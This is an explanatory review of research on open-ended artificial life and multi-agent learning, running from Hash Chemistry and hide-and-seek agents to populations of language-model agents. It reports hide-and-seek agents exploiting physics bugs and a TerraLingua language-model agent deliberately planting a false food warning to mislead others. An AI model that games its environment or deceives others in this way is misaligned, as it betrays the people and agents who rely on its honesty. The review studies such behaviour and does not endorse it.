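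Sayama showed this in a model called Hash Chemistry, in which particles of 1,000 types drift around a square. The simulation repeatedly picks a random group of nearby particles and applies a hash function to it, which turns any data into an arbitrary number but always gives the same number for the same data. A group with a high number is more likely to be copied, and one with a low number is more likely to disappear.

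Single particles soon exhausted the 1,000 types, but the number of different groups that had been copied grew at an almost constant rate throughout the 2,000 steps. Groups also slowly became larger. Sayama's fitted curve for average size rises from 3.4 particles at step 100 to 4.3 at step 2,000. When Sayama drew a new random number for each evaluation, so that a successful group couldn't keep its advantage, every population died out.

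The larger groups can't do anything that smaller ones can't. A hash function sets each group's score, so a group of particle types 12 and 407 gets a score unrelated to that of a group of types 12 and 408. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the parts work well together. Evolution also can't improve a group gradually, because changing one particle gives the group an unrelated score.

A newer version makes the difference between size and function clearer. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, replaced the groups with connected patterns of cells on a grid. The simulation picks two occupied cells at random, and whichever of their patterns has the higher hash score copies itself over the other. Larger patterns are picked more often because they have more cells. A pattern that covers 10 percent of the occupied cells takes part in 19 percent of contests, while one that covers 1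 percent takes part in 2 percent.

On grids 200 to 300 cells wide, the average pattern stayed at two or three cells. In longer runs on the 200-cell grid, new patterns kept appearing without getting larger. On grids 320 to 400 cells wide, at least half of the runs ended in runaway growth, in which one pattern spread over about 65 percent of the grid. As average pattern size rose on these grids, the average hash score tended to fall. When opposite edges of the grid were joined, so that they no longer cut off growing patterns, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, including those on small grids.

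These patterns grew because they occupied space, which gave them more chances to copy themselves. Horiguchi and Sayama acknowledge that size is only a simple proxy for complexity. Hash Chemistry is good evidence that combining parts can keep producing variety, but it doesn't show that the variety becomes more useful.

Another way to enlarge the range of possibilities is to give organisms more to do. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* recommends a rich environment and organisms whose own organization can evolve. Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue in *JaxLife* that earlier worlds weren't expressive enough, since agents in them couldn't communicate about mathematics or build advanced machines. Agents in *JaxLife* could program robots, which could carry out any computation if the world were infinitely large. The researchers hand-designed robots that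 made land more fertile, patrolled an area or transported agents.

Agents in JaxLife evolved to use robots. In one run, agents and robots formed a diagonal strip of productive land and traveled along it, and energy use rose sharply, but later the strip collapsed and energy use declined. Evolution may therefore fail to reach or keep a complex behavior even in a world that allows it.

### Selection for speed

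A more complex genome also takes longer to copy. Avida partly compensated in the 2003 experiment by giving organisms processor time in proportion to their genome length. Even so, populations that could earn a reward only for EQU tended to have smaller genomes and shorter generations than those that could earn all nine rewards. Extra instructions were mostly a burden without rewards for the simpler functions.

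This pressure helps explain why programs in Tierra shrank, but not all of Tierra's stagnation, since evolution also stalled when Ray removed the advantage of being small. Reducing the penalty for complexity doesn't help much if organisms gain nothing from being more complex.

### Larger worlds and better senses

Bigger worlds hold more organisms, so more mutations arise and the population is less likely to die out by chance. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, Harvard's Kempner Institute, 2025) tested how much size matters. Its largest worlds had more than a million grid cells and over 60,000 agents, each controlled by a small neural network. The agents had no assigned score. They had to collect water, energy and biomass, the material they need to exist and reproduce, and their offspring inherited slightly mutated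 networks.

One map had water next to a beach. Agents wandered onto the beach, couldn't find their way back and died there, which left their biomass on land. As biomass in the water ran low, the population shrank. Agents could solve this by "mining", which meant walking inland to collect biomass and returning to the water. A population counted as mining if the free biomass on land fell by at least 10 percent from its peak.

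They ran four populations at each of five world sizes, with and without a compass that told agents which way they were facing:

| Width of the world | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | Without compass: mined | Without compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In a follow-up with 192 runs, the compass increased the rate at which populations discovered mining about 35-fold, while widening the world from 128 to 512 cells increased it about sixfold. The wider world began with 16 times as many agents, so much of its advantage could come from having more mutations to try. Populations in the smaller world also went extinct at about 25 times the rate of those in the wider one. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained,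 But Evolves?*, that a larger population has more time to recover from early setbacks.

The experiment shows that world size and senses can make a particular behavior evolve more reliably, but not that a large world keeps producing new behaviors. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, agents cleared the beach within 200,000 steps, and the population stayed largely stable from then until the run ended at 2 million steps. Walsman doesn't know whether producing something as intelligent as an octopus would require a much larger world or just a well-designed small one.

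### New kinds of individual

In nature, complexity also increased through major transitions, such as the one from single cells to animals. Most artificial worlds can't produce such transitions, because the program defines in advance what counts as an individual. Even Goldsby's multicellular bodies grew in separate compartments, and the simulation's rules determined when a new body was founded.

In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, Moreno and Ofria (2021) removed the compartments. All cells lived on one grid, and a cell could keep an offspring in its group or expel it to start a new group. Groups evolved several life cycles. In one, new groups formed inside their parent group and replaced it from the inside out.

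Cells reproduced less inside a group than at its edge, where they were less likely to overwrite other members. They also shared more resources with group members than with unrelated neighbors. In one strain, 15 percent of cell deaths were self-destruction.

But Moreno and Ofria had supplied much of what a group needs. Cells carried labels that showed which group they belonged to, and groups aged so that new ones could replace them. In some runs, medium-sized groups also collected more resources per cell. *Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks* (2024) contrasts this with the VitaNova simulation, in which agents formed reproducing groups without direct rewards for cooperating or staying together. The criticism is only partly fair, because cells also shared resources and held back from reproducing when Moreno and Ofria removed the bonus for medium-sized groups, though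 the cells had labels in every run.

*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) describes a later experiment on what happened after multicellular groups had evolved. The researchers ran 40 populations and studied one that had unusual, asymmetrical groups. Over 101 periods of three hours each, that population produced ten distinct body forms. Its complexity, measured as the number of instructions that contributed to fitness, peaked at 48 around period 39, then leveled off and fell.

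Part of the fall may be a measurement problem, because later organisms ran more slowly and the tests covered fewer of their generations. But organisms sometimes did better with less complexity. One late form had fewer than 10 useful instructions, down from more than 30 before it appeared, yet one specimen outcompeted the population from the previous period. Becoming multicellular allowed new body forms in this world, but it didn't keep complexity growing.

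### Goals that lead search astray

When researchers assign fitness, the score can block progress. Suppose a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it gets to the exit, measured in a straight line. A robot that reaches a dead end beside the exit scores well, while the correct route may lead away from the exit at first. Selection then removes the robots that start along the correct route.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley dropped the goal and selected robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. This method, called novelty search, stops rewarding a dead end once enough robots have reached it. According to Moreno and colleagues, novelty search showed that encouraging diversity with no adaptive value can lead to previously unreachable adaptations. The harmful mutation that preceded EQU is similar, because a search that kept only improvements would have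 discarded it.

Novelty search requires the researcher to choose how to measure difference. If the measure compares only where robots end up, it won't detect a new way of walking, and a finite maze eventually runs out of new places. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) applies a related idea to Lenia, a world of smoothly changing patterns, by favoring patterns whose measured features are rare in the population.

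POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, evolved problems along with their solutions. It generated obstacle courses for simulated walkers, kept courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and tried walkers from one course on others. A skill learned on one course could therefore help a walker complete another, without the researchers planning the sequence. Hillis had already evolved test cases alongside sorting networks, but his networks had only one problem to solve. *TerraLingua* (2026) objects that POET still pursues a fixed objective, completing the task. POET can also produce only the kinds of obstacles that its designers made possible.

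### Novelty from language models

Since late 2024, researchers have used models trained on human text and images to measure novelty instead of defining it by hand. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes ASAL, a system that feeds videos of simulations to a model trained on images and text. One version searches for simulations that keep producing images unlike their earlier ones. ASAL found unfamiliar patterns in Lenia and in Boids, a simulation of flocking, and new cellular automata that the researchers consider open-ended.

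In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model Gemma-3 also set the goals. It proposed a target in words, the simulation evolved toward it, and Gemma-3 then proposed another. Gemma-3 received only the latest target, so the earlier ones didn't constrain it. This led to more novelty across rounds, but it also meant the rounds didn't necessarily build on each other.

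In both systems, the rules of the simulated world generate the patterns, but the standard for novelty comes from the model's training data. A model that compares images can give a high score to a new shape that does nothing new, and it can miss a new ability that looks like an old one. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) replaced the model with an explicit formula based on how a system's behavior differs between scales. Simulations selected with the formula scored higher on separate measures of complexity than ones with random settings. A formula is easier to inspect than a model, but it also fixes in advance what the search will favor.

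The training data matters even more when a language model generates the mutations. In *Evolutionary ecology of words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025), each agent on a grid carries the name of an animal. When two agents meet, the simulation uses the model Gemma-2 to determine which animal is stronger, and the winner's name replaces the loser's. To mutate a name, the simulation picks from a list of similar species generated by Gemma-2.

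A run with 200 agents produced 3,704 different names in 2,000 steps. Blue whales were most common at first, then venomous and poisonous animals, and finally a malaria parasite, which reached 60 percent of the population. Nobody specified this sequence. It depended on which names met and how they mutated. But the prompts asked for existing species, so the simulation didn't invent new ones, apart from any names the model made up by mistake. The model took the rest from what it had learned in training, and it also judged how strong each species was.

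The origin of novelty is harder to determine in *TerraLingua*, where language-model agents need energy, have limited lifespans and can leave notes that outlast them. In one run, an agent left path markers that others later used to navigate and find food. In another series of notes, some agents ordered everyone to report to a "command hub", and others responded with manifestos for freedom.

The path markers contained information about that particular world, which the model couldn't have learned in training. The manifestos resemble a kind of text the model must have seen many times, so they aren't good evidence that the agents invented politics, though their timing may depend on events in the simulation. A better test would use a world with unfamiliar rules and measure whether notes that build on earlier ones help agents survive.

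### Finding the barrier

In *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria propose measuring the obstacles to further innovation in a system, because progress toward open-endedness is so hard to quantify. Researchers could then test explanations that are otherwise easy to assert about any world that stagnates.

Several of the experiments above were tests of this kind. Rewarding simpler functions allowed EQU to evolve in Avida, so the lack of stepping stones had been a barrier. Joining the edges of a small grid allowed patterns in Hash Chemistry to grow, so the edges had limited their size. On the beach, most populations without a compass died out even in a world 512 cells wide, while all those with one survived in a world 256 cells wide.

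A negative result is harder to interpret, because one barrier can hide the effect of removing another. In the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU, trying nearly twice as many genotypes didn't help, but it might have if the simpler functions had also earned rewards. Researchers may have to remove two barriers together to see the effect of removing either.

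## Learning agents in shared worlds

In most of the worlds described so far, an agent kept the same program or network connections all its life, and the population changed because some agents left more copies than others. A learning agent changes its own behavior. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several learning agents share a world, and each adjusts a neural network to collect more reward, without any of them having to reproduce or die.

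At every step, the network receives what the agent can see and outputs an action, such as moving forward. The world then gives the agent a reward, which is often zero. Training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward, counted as

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1. At 0.99, a common value, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of an immediate one. The other agents are part of the surroundings, so an agent's task changes whenever they learn something.

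The experimenter chooses the reward, just as they choose how to assign fitness. But a high reward changes the agent that receives it, while high fitness changes how many copies of an agent exist.

### Gathering and hunting

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind objected that real cooperation takes a series of actions, which agents first have to learn. They built two games, called sequential social dilemmas, in which "cooperate" and "defect" stand for whole courses of behavior whose average payoffs form a social dilemma.

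In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, but the shooter has the apples to itself while the rival is gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back more slowly or removed rivals stayed away longer.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, any wolf nearby gets a reward, and each gets more if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some found each other before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

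The payoffs in both games often formed a prisoner's dilemma, so a simple game model would treat the two alike. But larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, so greater learning capacity had no fixed effect on cooperation. Leibo and colleagues explain that the larger networks were better at learning the harder behavior in each game. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

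Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, so these agents had more reason to attack. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a longer future instead favors cooperation, because players have time to retaliate against defectors.

### A built-in dislike of inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to make agents cooperate by changing what they found rewarding. Groups of five played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to remove waste from a distant water source, which earns them nothing directly. In Harvest, apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby, and never if agents have picked the area bare. Agents could also fine each other, which took 1 point from the sender and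 50 from the target. Ordinary learning agents did badly in both games.

The researchers then subtracted two penalties from each agent's reward, borrowing a formula from behavioral economics. Let *eᵢ* be the total of agent *i*'s recent rewards, with older ones counting less. If *rᵢ* is the reward from the game, the agent learns from

*uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (*α*/4) Σ max(*eⱼ* − *eᵢ*, 0) − (*β*/4) Σ max(*eᵢ* − *eⱼ*, 0),

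where the sums run over the other four agents. The first penalty applies when others are doing better and the second when they are doing worse. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt, and got their strongest results with *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. For example, if one agent has a recent total of 6 and the others have 2 each, an envious agent among the four loses 5/4 × 4, or 5. If the leader is a guilty agent, it loses 0.05/4 × 16, or 0.2.

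In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group could feel guilt, two of them consistently removed waste, and the group collected far more apples. Envy didn't help in Cleanup. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five stopped the others from picking too much by fining them. The fines used up a large part of the gain.

In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. The penalties seem to work by giving an agent immediate feedback on a selfish act whose damage to the group appears much later.

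The designers wrote this dislike of inequality into the agents' rewards, so the agents didn't acquire it from living together. In Cleanup, selfish agents could exploit guilty ones, so cooperation lasted only when most of the group was guilty.

### Hide and seek

Agents can also learn skills by competing, even when nobody rewards those skills directly. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and ramps, and agents could lock objects in place. At each step, hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

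Each team's new strategy gave the other a new problem to solve. The sequence below combines the paper's figures with the count for the final stage in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early games | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps to the shelters and jump in |
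| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when hiders locked the ramps. They hadn't foreseen that seekers could ride boxes, which was possible because the simulation let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. OpenAI reported other exploits, listed by the technology publisher Packt. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to get rid of ramps, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a ramp from the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders ran away endlessly with a box. Sims's evolved swimmers had exploited errors in simulated physics in much the same way, but the box riding also extended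 the arms race by two stages.

Baker and colleagues write that the possible strategies in this world are limited and that agents probably won't get past the sixth stage. The objects and the goal never changed, and once hiders locked the boxes and ramps, seekers had nothing to climb. When the researchers varied the arena less from game to game, fewer stages appeared. Similarly, coevolution with parasites in Avida made hosts more complex, but their complexity didn't keep rising.

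The skills also transferred poorly. The researchers gave trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and let them continue learning. On three tasks, these agents did slightly better than both untrained agents and agents trained to explore. On a task that required building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than untrained agents, although they had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games.

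Baker saw patterns similar to those in evolution, though he told Quanta Magazine, "We aren't doing evolution in this environment." He compared a newly learned skill to a beneficial mutation that pressures everyone else to adapt.

### Arbitrary rules as practice

Fines helped agents in Harvest, but agents have to learn how to punish others. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) tested whether a pointless rule could give agents practice at this. A journal published the study the next year as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

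Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one color were poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate one, every further berry became worth only 1 point to it. The delay made it very hard to learn which color was poisonous.

Some populations had a rule against eating the poisonous berry. An agent that broke it was marked by a change of color that the other agents could see but it couldn't. Agents could zap each other with a beam, and the target lost 35 points. The sender lost 20 points for zapping an unmarked agent and gained 15 for zapping a marked one. Other populations also had a second, "silly" rule against eating a harmless berry.

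Populations without rules never learned to avoid the poison. With one rule, agents first became better at punishing and then began to avoid the forbidden berry. With two rules, agents had more violations to practice punishing, and they learned to avoid the poison better. The researchers also tested agents alone in an empty room with a single berry, and agents from populations with two rules were again more reluctant to eat it when it was poisonous. Across 15 populations with one rule, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79).

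The silly rule improved the group's health more than its total reward, which it raised only in the middle of training. Each justified punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, because the punisher gains 15 and the target loses 35.

Both rules were built into the environment, which also marked violators and rewarded any agent that punished them. The agents punished for that reward and not out of concern for the group, so there was no need to explain why anyone would enforce a rule when doing so leaves the punisher worse off.

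*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) examined where the rules come from. Its agents inferred rules from how others behaved, and groups converged on shared rules even when they started with none. Newcomers learned the rules too, so the rules persisted as the population changed. The agents complied with whatever rules they inferred, and the study does not explain what would motivate them to do so.

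### Cooperating with strangers

Agents that train together may learn to cooperate only with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a DeepMind test suite that checks for this by placing trained agents in a familiar world with unfamiliar partners. The suite had 21 worlds and about 85 tests. In some tests the trained agents were the majority and had to cope with a few strangers, while in others they were the minority and had to fit in with the strangers' habits. For example, some of the strangers in the Cleanup world removed waste only if others did.

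The researchers trained agents for a billion steps in each world, using three learning methods. With each method, they also trained a "prosocial" version whose agents shared all rewards equally. On average, prosocial agents scored lower with strangers than selfish agents did. In a version of the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating scores highest if the other player cooperates and lowest if the other player defects, two of the prosocial types did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. With strangers, their scores fell closer to those of agents that acted at random. They had met only cooperators in training, so they hadn't learned to protect themselves from defectors.

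Cleanup was an exception because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better there than random agents. The strangers usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents, so a low score can mean that an agent was generous to partners who took advantage of it.

Another test filled a world with copies of one agent. In a game based on chemical reactions, some agents that had done well together did badly with copies of themselves, because each had learned one role and relied on other agents to fill the others. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that without tests with unfamiliar partners, researchers can mistake this dependence for progress.

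Agents have since become better at working with strangers who share their goal. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents only with copies of themselves, but in many different environments, and they then cooperated with new partners, including people, in environments they had never seen. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues point out that training with more varied partners often isn't enough. They made parts of a game off-limits during training, which exposed agents to many kinds of imperfect play. The agents then worked better with unfamiliar partners, including people. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) reports that learning social norms also helps.

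These results don't solve the problem that prosocial agents had in the stag hunt. A partner with a different goal may gain by exploiting whoever cooperates, whereas an unskilled partner with the same goal makes mistakes. Researchers are still developing ways to measure how agents handle such conflicts. *Beyond the high score* (2025) profiles the cooperative abilities of entries to a Melting Pot contest, and *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends this kind of test to language models.

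### Learning compared with evolution

Hughes and colleagues had left open whether evolution could produce a dislike of inequality. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined learning and evolution in Cleanup and Harvest to test whether agents could evolve a concern for others. Each agent learned as it played, from its own score plus the output of a tiny second network that took every player's recent rewards as input. Mutation and selection slowly changed this second network, which determined how much the agent cared about the others' rewards.

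| Second network | Who played together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random agents | About 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No better |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's score | Random agents | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected by that agent's score | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high in both |
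| One shared by the group, selected by the group's score | Random agents | About as high |

Grouping similar agents and selecting by group performance therefore favored cooperation here, as they had favored useful signals in the evolved robots. As in the Avida experiments on altruism, the researchers' software identified the cooperators. In Cleanup, it did this by counting how often each agent had cleaned in its last game.

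But grouping cooperators together didn't help agents that had no second network. A likely reason is that an agent surrounded by cooperators can still earn more by defecting, and a learning agent, unlike one with a fixed, inherited strategy, can discover this and switch during its own life.

Relatedness also has a different effect on learning agents. In hide and seek, all hiders and seekers used copies of the same network, yet the two teams worked against each other because their rewards were opposed. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network, the same six stages appeared, although they took more games. Cloned robots evolved to help each other because helping a clone spreads the helper's own genes. A learning agent learns only from its own reward, so two copies will cooperate reliably only if their rewards favor cooperation.

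The experimenter can also protect a trait that selection would remove. The envious agent in Harvest lost reward each time it fined another agent, while the whole group benefited from the apples it saved. It stayed envious however little reward it earned, because the experimenters had fixed its formula. When Wang and colleagues let agents' concern for others evolve, selecting agents by individual score and matching them with random partners, the agents tended to become more selfish.

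## Populations of language-model agents

The learning agents that gathered apples or built shelters started with random networks, so they had to learn any cooperation from the rewards in their world. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including stories about fairness and textbooks on game theory, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful. Cooperation among such models may therefore come from their training rather than from anything that happened in the group. In *TerraLingua*, for example, one agent announced at the first time step, before it had interacted with anyone, that it was "here to explore and cooperate."

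In the experiments below, the agents' weights (the numbers set in training) never change. Agents that use the same model differ only in the text they receive, such as instructions, advice or notes. This text is also what one generation passes to the next.

### A donation game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether populations of language models become more cooperative over generations. Twelve agents began with 10 units of a resource each and played 12 rounds in random pairs. In each pair, one agent could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. Agents took turns giving and receiving and never met the same partner twice, so they couldn't repay anyone directly.

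They could still cooperate through reputation, because a giver saw how much its partner had last given, how much the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. In theory, giving only to those who have given can resist free riders if

*qb* > *c*,

where *q* is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation. With a benefit of twice the cost, *q* has to exceed one half. But this strategy shares tit for tat's weakness: agents that give to everyone can become common and let free riders return. More stable norms let an agent refuse a stingy partner without losing its own good reputation, which requires information about the partner's earlier behavior.

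After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies. Each model had five runs of ten generations. Average resources rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable improvement with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined in every run with GPT-4o. But two of the five Claude runs did not produce cooperation. Agents in those two runs gave 44 and 47 percent of their resources in the first generation, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish this.

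Final resources also exaggerate differences in generosity, because gifts multiply. Agents finish with an average of 10 units if nobody gives, about 394 if everyone always gives half, and 30,720 if everyone gives everything.

In another version, agents could punish a partner by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of the partner's. Claude agents punished in 0.06 percent of encounters, and their average resources rose. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters, and their average resources fell sharply.

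All three models date from 2024, so their ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Why the populations changed matters more, and the experiment doesn't settle that. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they were given, while new GPT-4o agents often wrote less generous ones. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this kind of bias could explain part of the trend. They also warn that some games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's. A model given a famous game could repeat an answer from its training data.

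### Selection or rewriting?

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separated selection from this kind of bias, though it used arithmetic problems rather than a social dilemma. Each population had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved one problem per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model with every task. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer.

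In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent lost money unless it was right at least 80 percent of the time. In the other, each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1, so an agent lost money if it used more than 100 tokens. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Agents didn't know the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't adapt deliberately.

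In a third condition there was no money. The simulation removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Here prompts could change only through rewriting and chance. There were ten runs per condition:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
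| Random removal | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Selection may not account for the whole rise to 94 percent, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the third condition, random removal. That was about half of the 57 points gained in the first market. The smaller rise wasn't statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The gap between 94 and 67 percent was significant, so selection did have an effect.

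Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though wrong answers carried no penalty there. Agents that wrote more were more accurate (correlation 0.82), so selection for short answers also removed accurate agents. Selection for some other trait could similarly change a population's level of cooperation if the two are linked.

### Assigned moral types

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents different moral dispositions and recorded which ones lasted. The agents used GPT-5-mini and lived in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers. A prompt assigned each agent one of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone and never robbed or fought, even if others hurt them. Reciprocal agents helped their families and anyone who treated others well in return. Kin-focused agents cared only about relatives and could harm anyone else.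 Selfish agents tried to live long and have many children, but helped nobody, not even those children.

Each run began with two agents of each type. Agents lost health over time and died when it reached zero or at age 20. Plants were a safe source of health. Hunting brought more, but failed attempts caused injuries, and hunting worked best in groups. Whoever killed the animal received all the food and could share it. Agents older than 4 with at least 12 health points could use 10 of them to have a child, which started with 3 points and inherited its parent's type exactly. Agents could also send messages, give health away, rob and fight.

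A type survived a run if any of its members were alive at step 80:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selfishness does badly in every setting. The totals fit this, with universal agents surviving in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. But when food was plentiful, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones, and the kin-focused agents, which joined group hunts and spent the surplus on their own families, did best. In the settings with four runs, the gap between universal and reciprocal agents was only one or two runs.

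When food was scarce, selfish agents attacked each other first, because they treated others of their type as direct competitors. Zhou and colleagues call this "self-purging" and present it as emerging from the agents' reasoning, but the prompts contributed a lot to it. They instructed selfish agents to be willing to steal and fight, showed every agent the others' types, and stated that type reliably determines behavior. Selfish agents also had a disadvantage unrelated to fighting, because their children started with 3 health points and got no help. In a separate run with only selfish agents, the population grew quickly and then nearly died out, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the agents' failure to hunt together when plants ran out.

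A second mechanism is that working out whom to trust takes time, and mistakes exclude useful partners. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to work with them. Universal agents helped everyone, so they didn't need to identify anyone's type, and others had no reason to see them as a threat. They survived in all four of these runs. Kin-focused agents also benefited for a while, because they seemed cooperative until others noticed that they helped only their families.

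The researchers supplied the idea of judging and punishing. They gave agents a memory form with fields for whether a hunter had shared fairly and how to retaliate, and instructed them to start planning retaliation if they had waited three steps for a share.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the first setting with two other models. Kin-focused agents again dominated most often, in 7 of 8 runs with Qwen-3.5 and 5 of 8 with Kimi-K2.5, compared with 6 of 8 with GPT-5-mini. These runs support the result for plentiful food, but not the broader conclusion about universal and reciprocal agents, which depends on the other three settings.

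They also tested whether rewording the prompts changed how well agents followed their assigned types. GPT-5 guessed each agent's type from its behavior and was right 89 percent of the time with the original prompts, and 87 and 86 percent with two reworded versions. This suggests the agents followed their types about equally well with all three wordings. The test didn't measure whether rewording would change which types survived.

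### Artifacts that outlast their makers

*TerraLingua* gave its agents no moral code. Twenty agents, all using a version of DeepSeek-R1, started on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy and lived for at most 100 steps. They could give energy to a neighbor, take it, or use it to produce a child. Children inherited slightly mutated personality traits such as agreeableness and dominance, which the researchers included partly to offset the cooperative habits of language models. Agents normally received only their current surroundings and a short memory they had written at the previous step. The main lasting records were artifacts, pieces of text that any agent could read, edit or destroy.

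A single run can produce thousands of artifacts, so the researchers had Claude models interpret the record after each run. This "AI anthropologist" labeled events such as altruism and aggression, checked the labels against the logs, scored each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5, and inferred which earlier artifacts had influenced it. Its analysis had no effect on the agents.

Altruistic acts appeared in every condition and often outnumbered purely individualistic ones, while conflict, deception and killing were rare. The researchers connect this to training on human ratings, which makes models more cooperative. In one case of deception, an agent used an artifact called FoodWarning1 to claim that food was sparse in the south. It wrote in its reasoning that the purpose was to mislead others so that it would have "a clear path." The robots with blue lights misled others without any such reasoning.

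The researchers ran each condition five times. These are the averages for five of the eight conditions:

| Condition | Steps until the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents can't read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Prompt explains only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |

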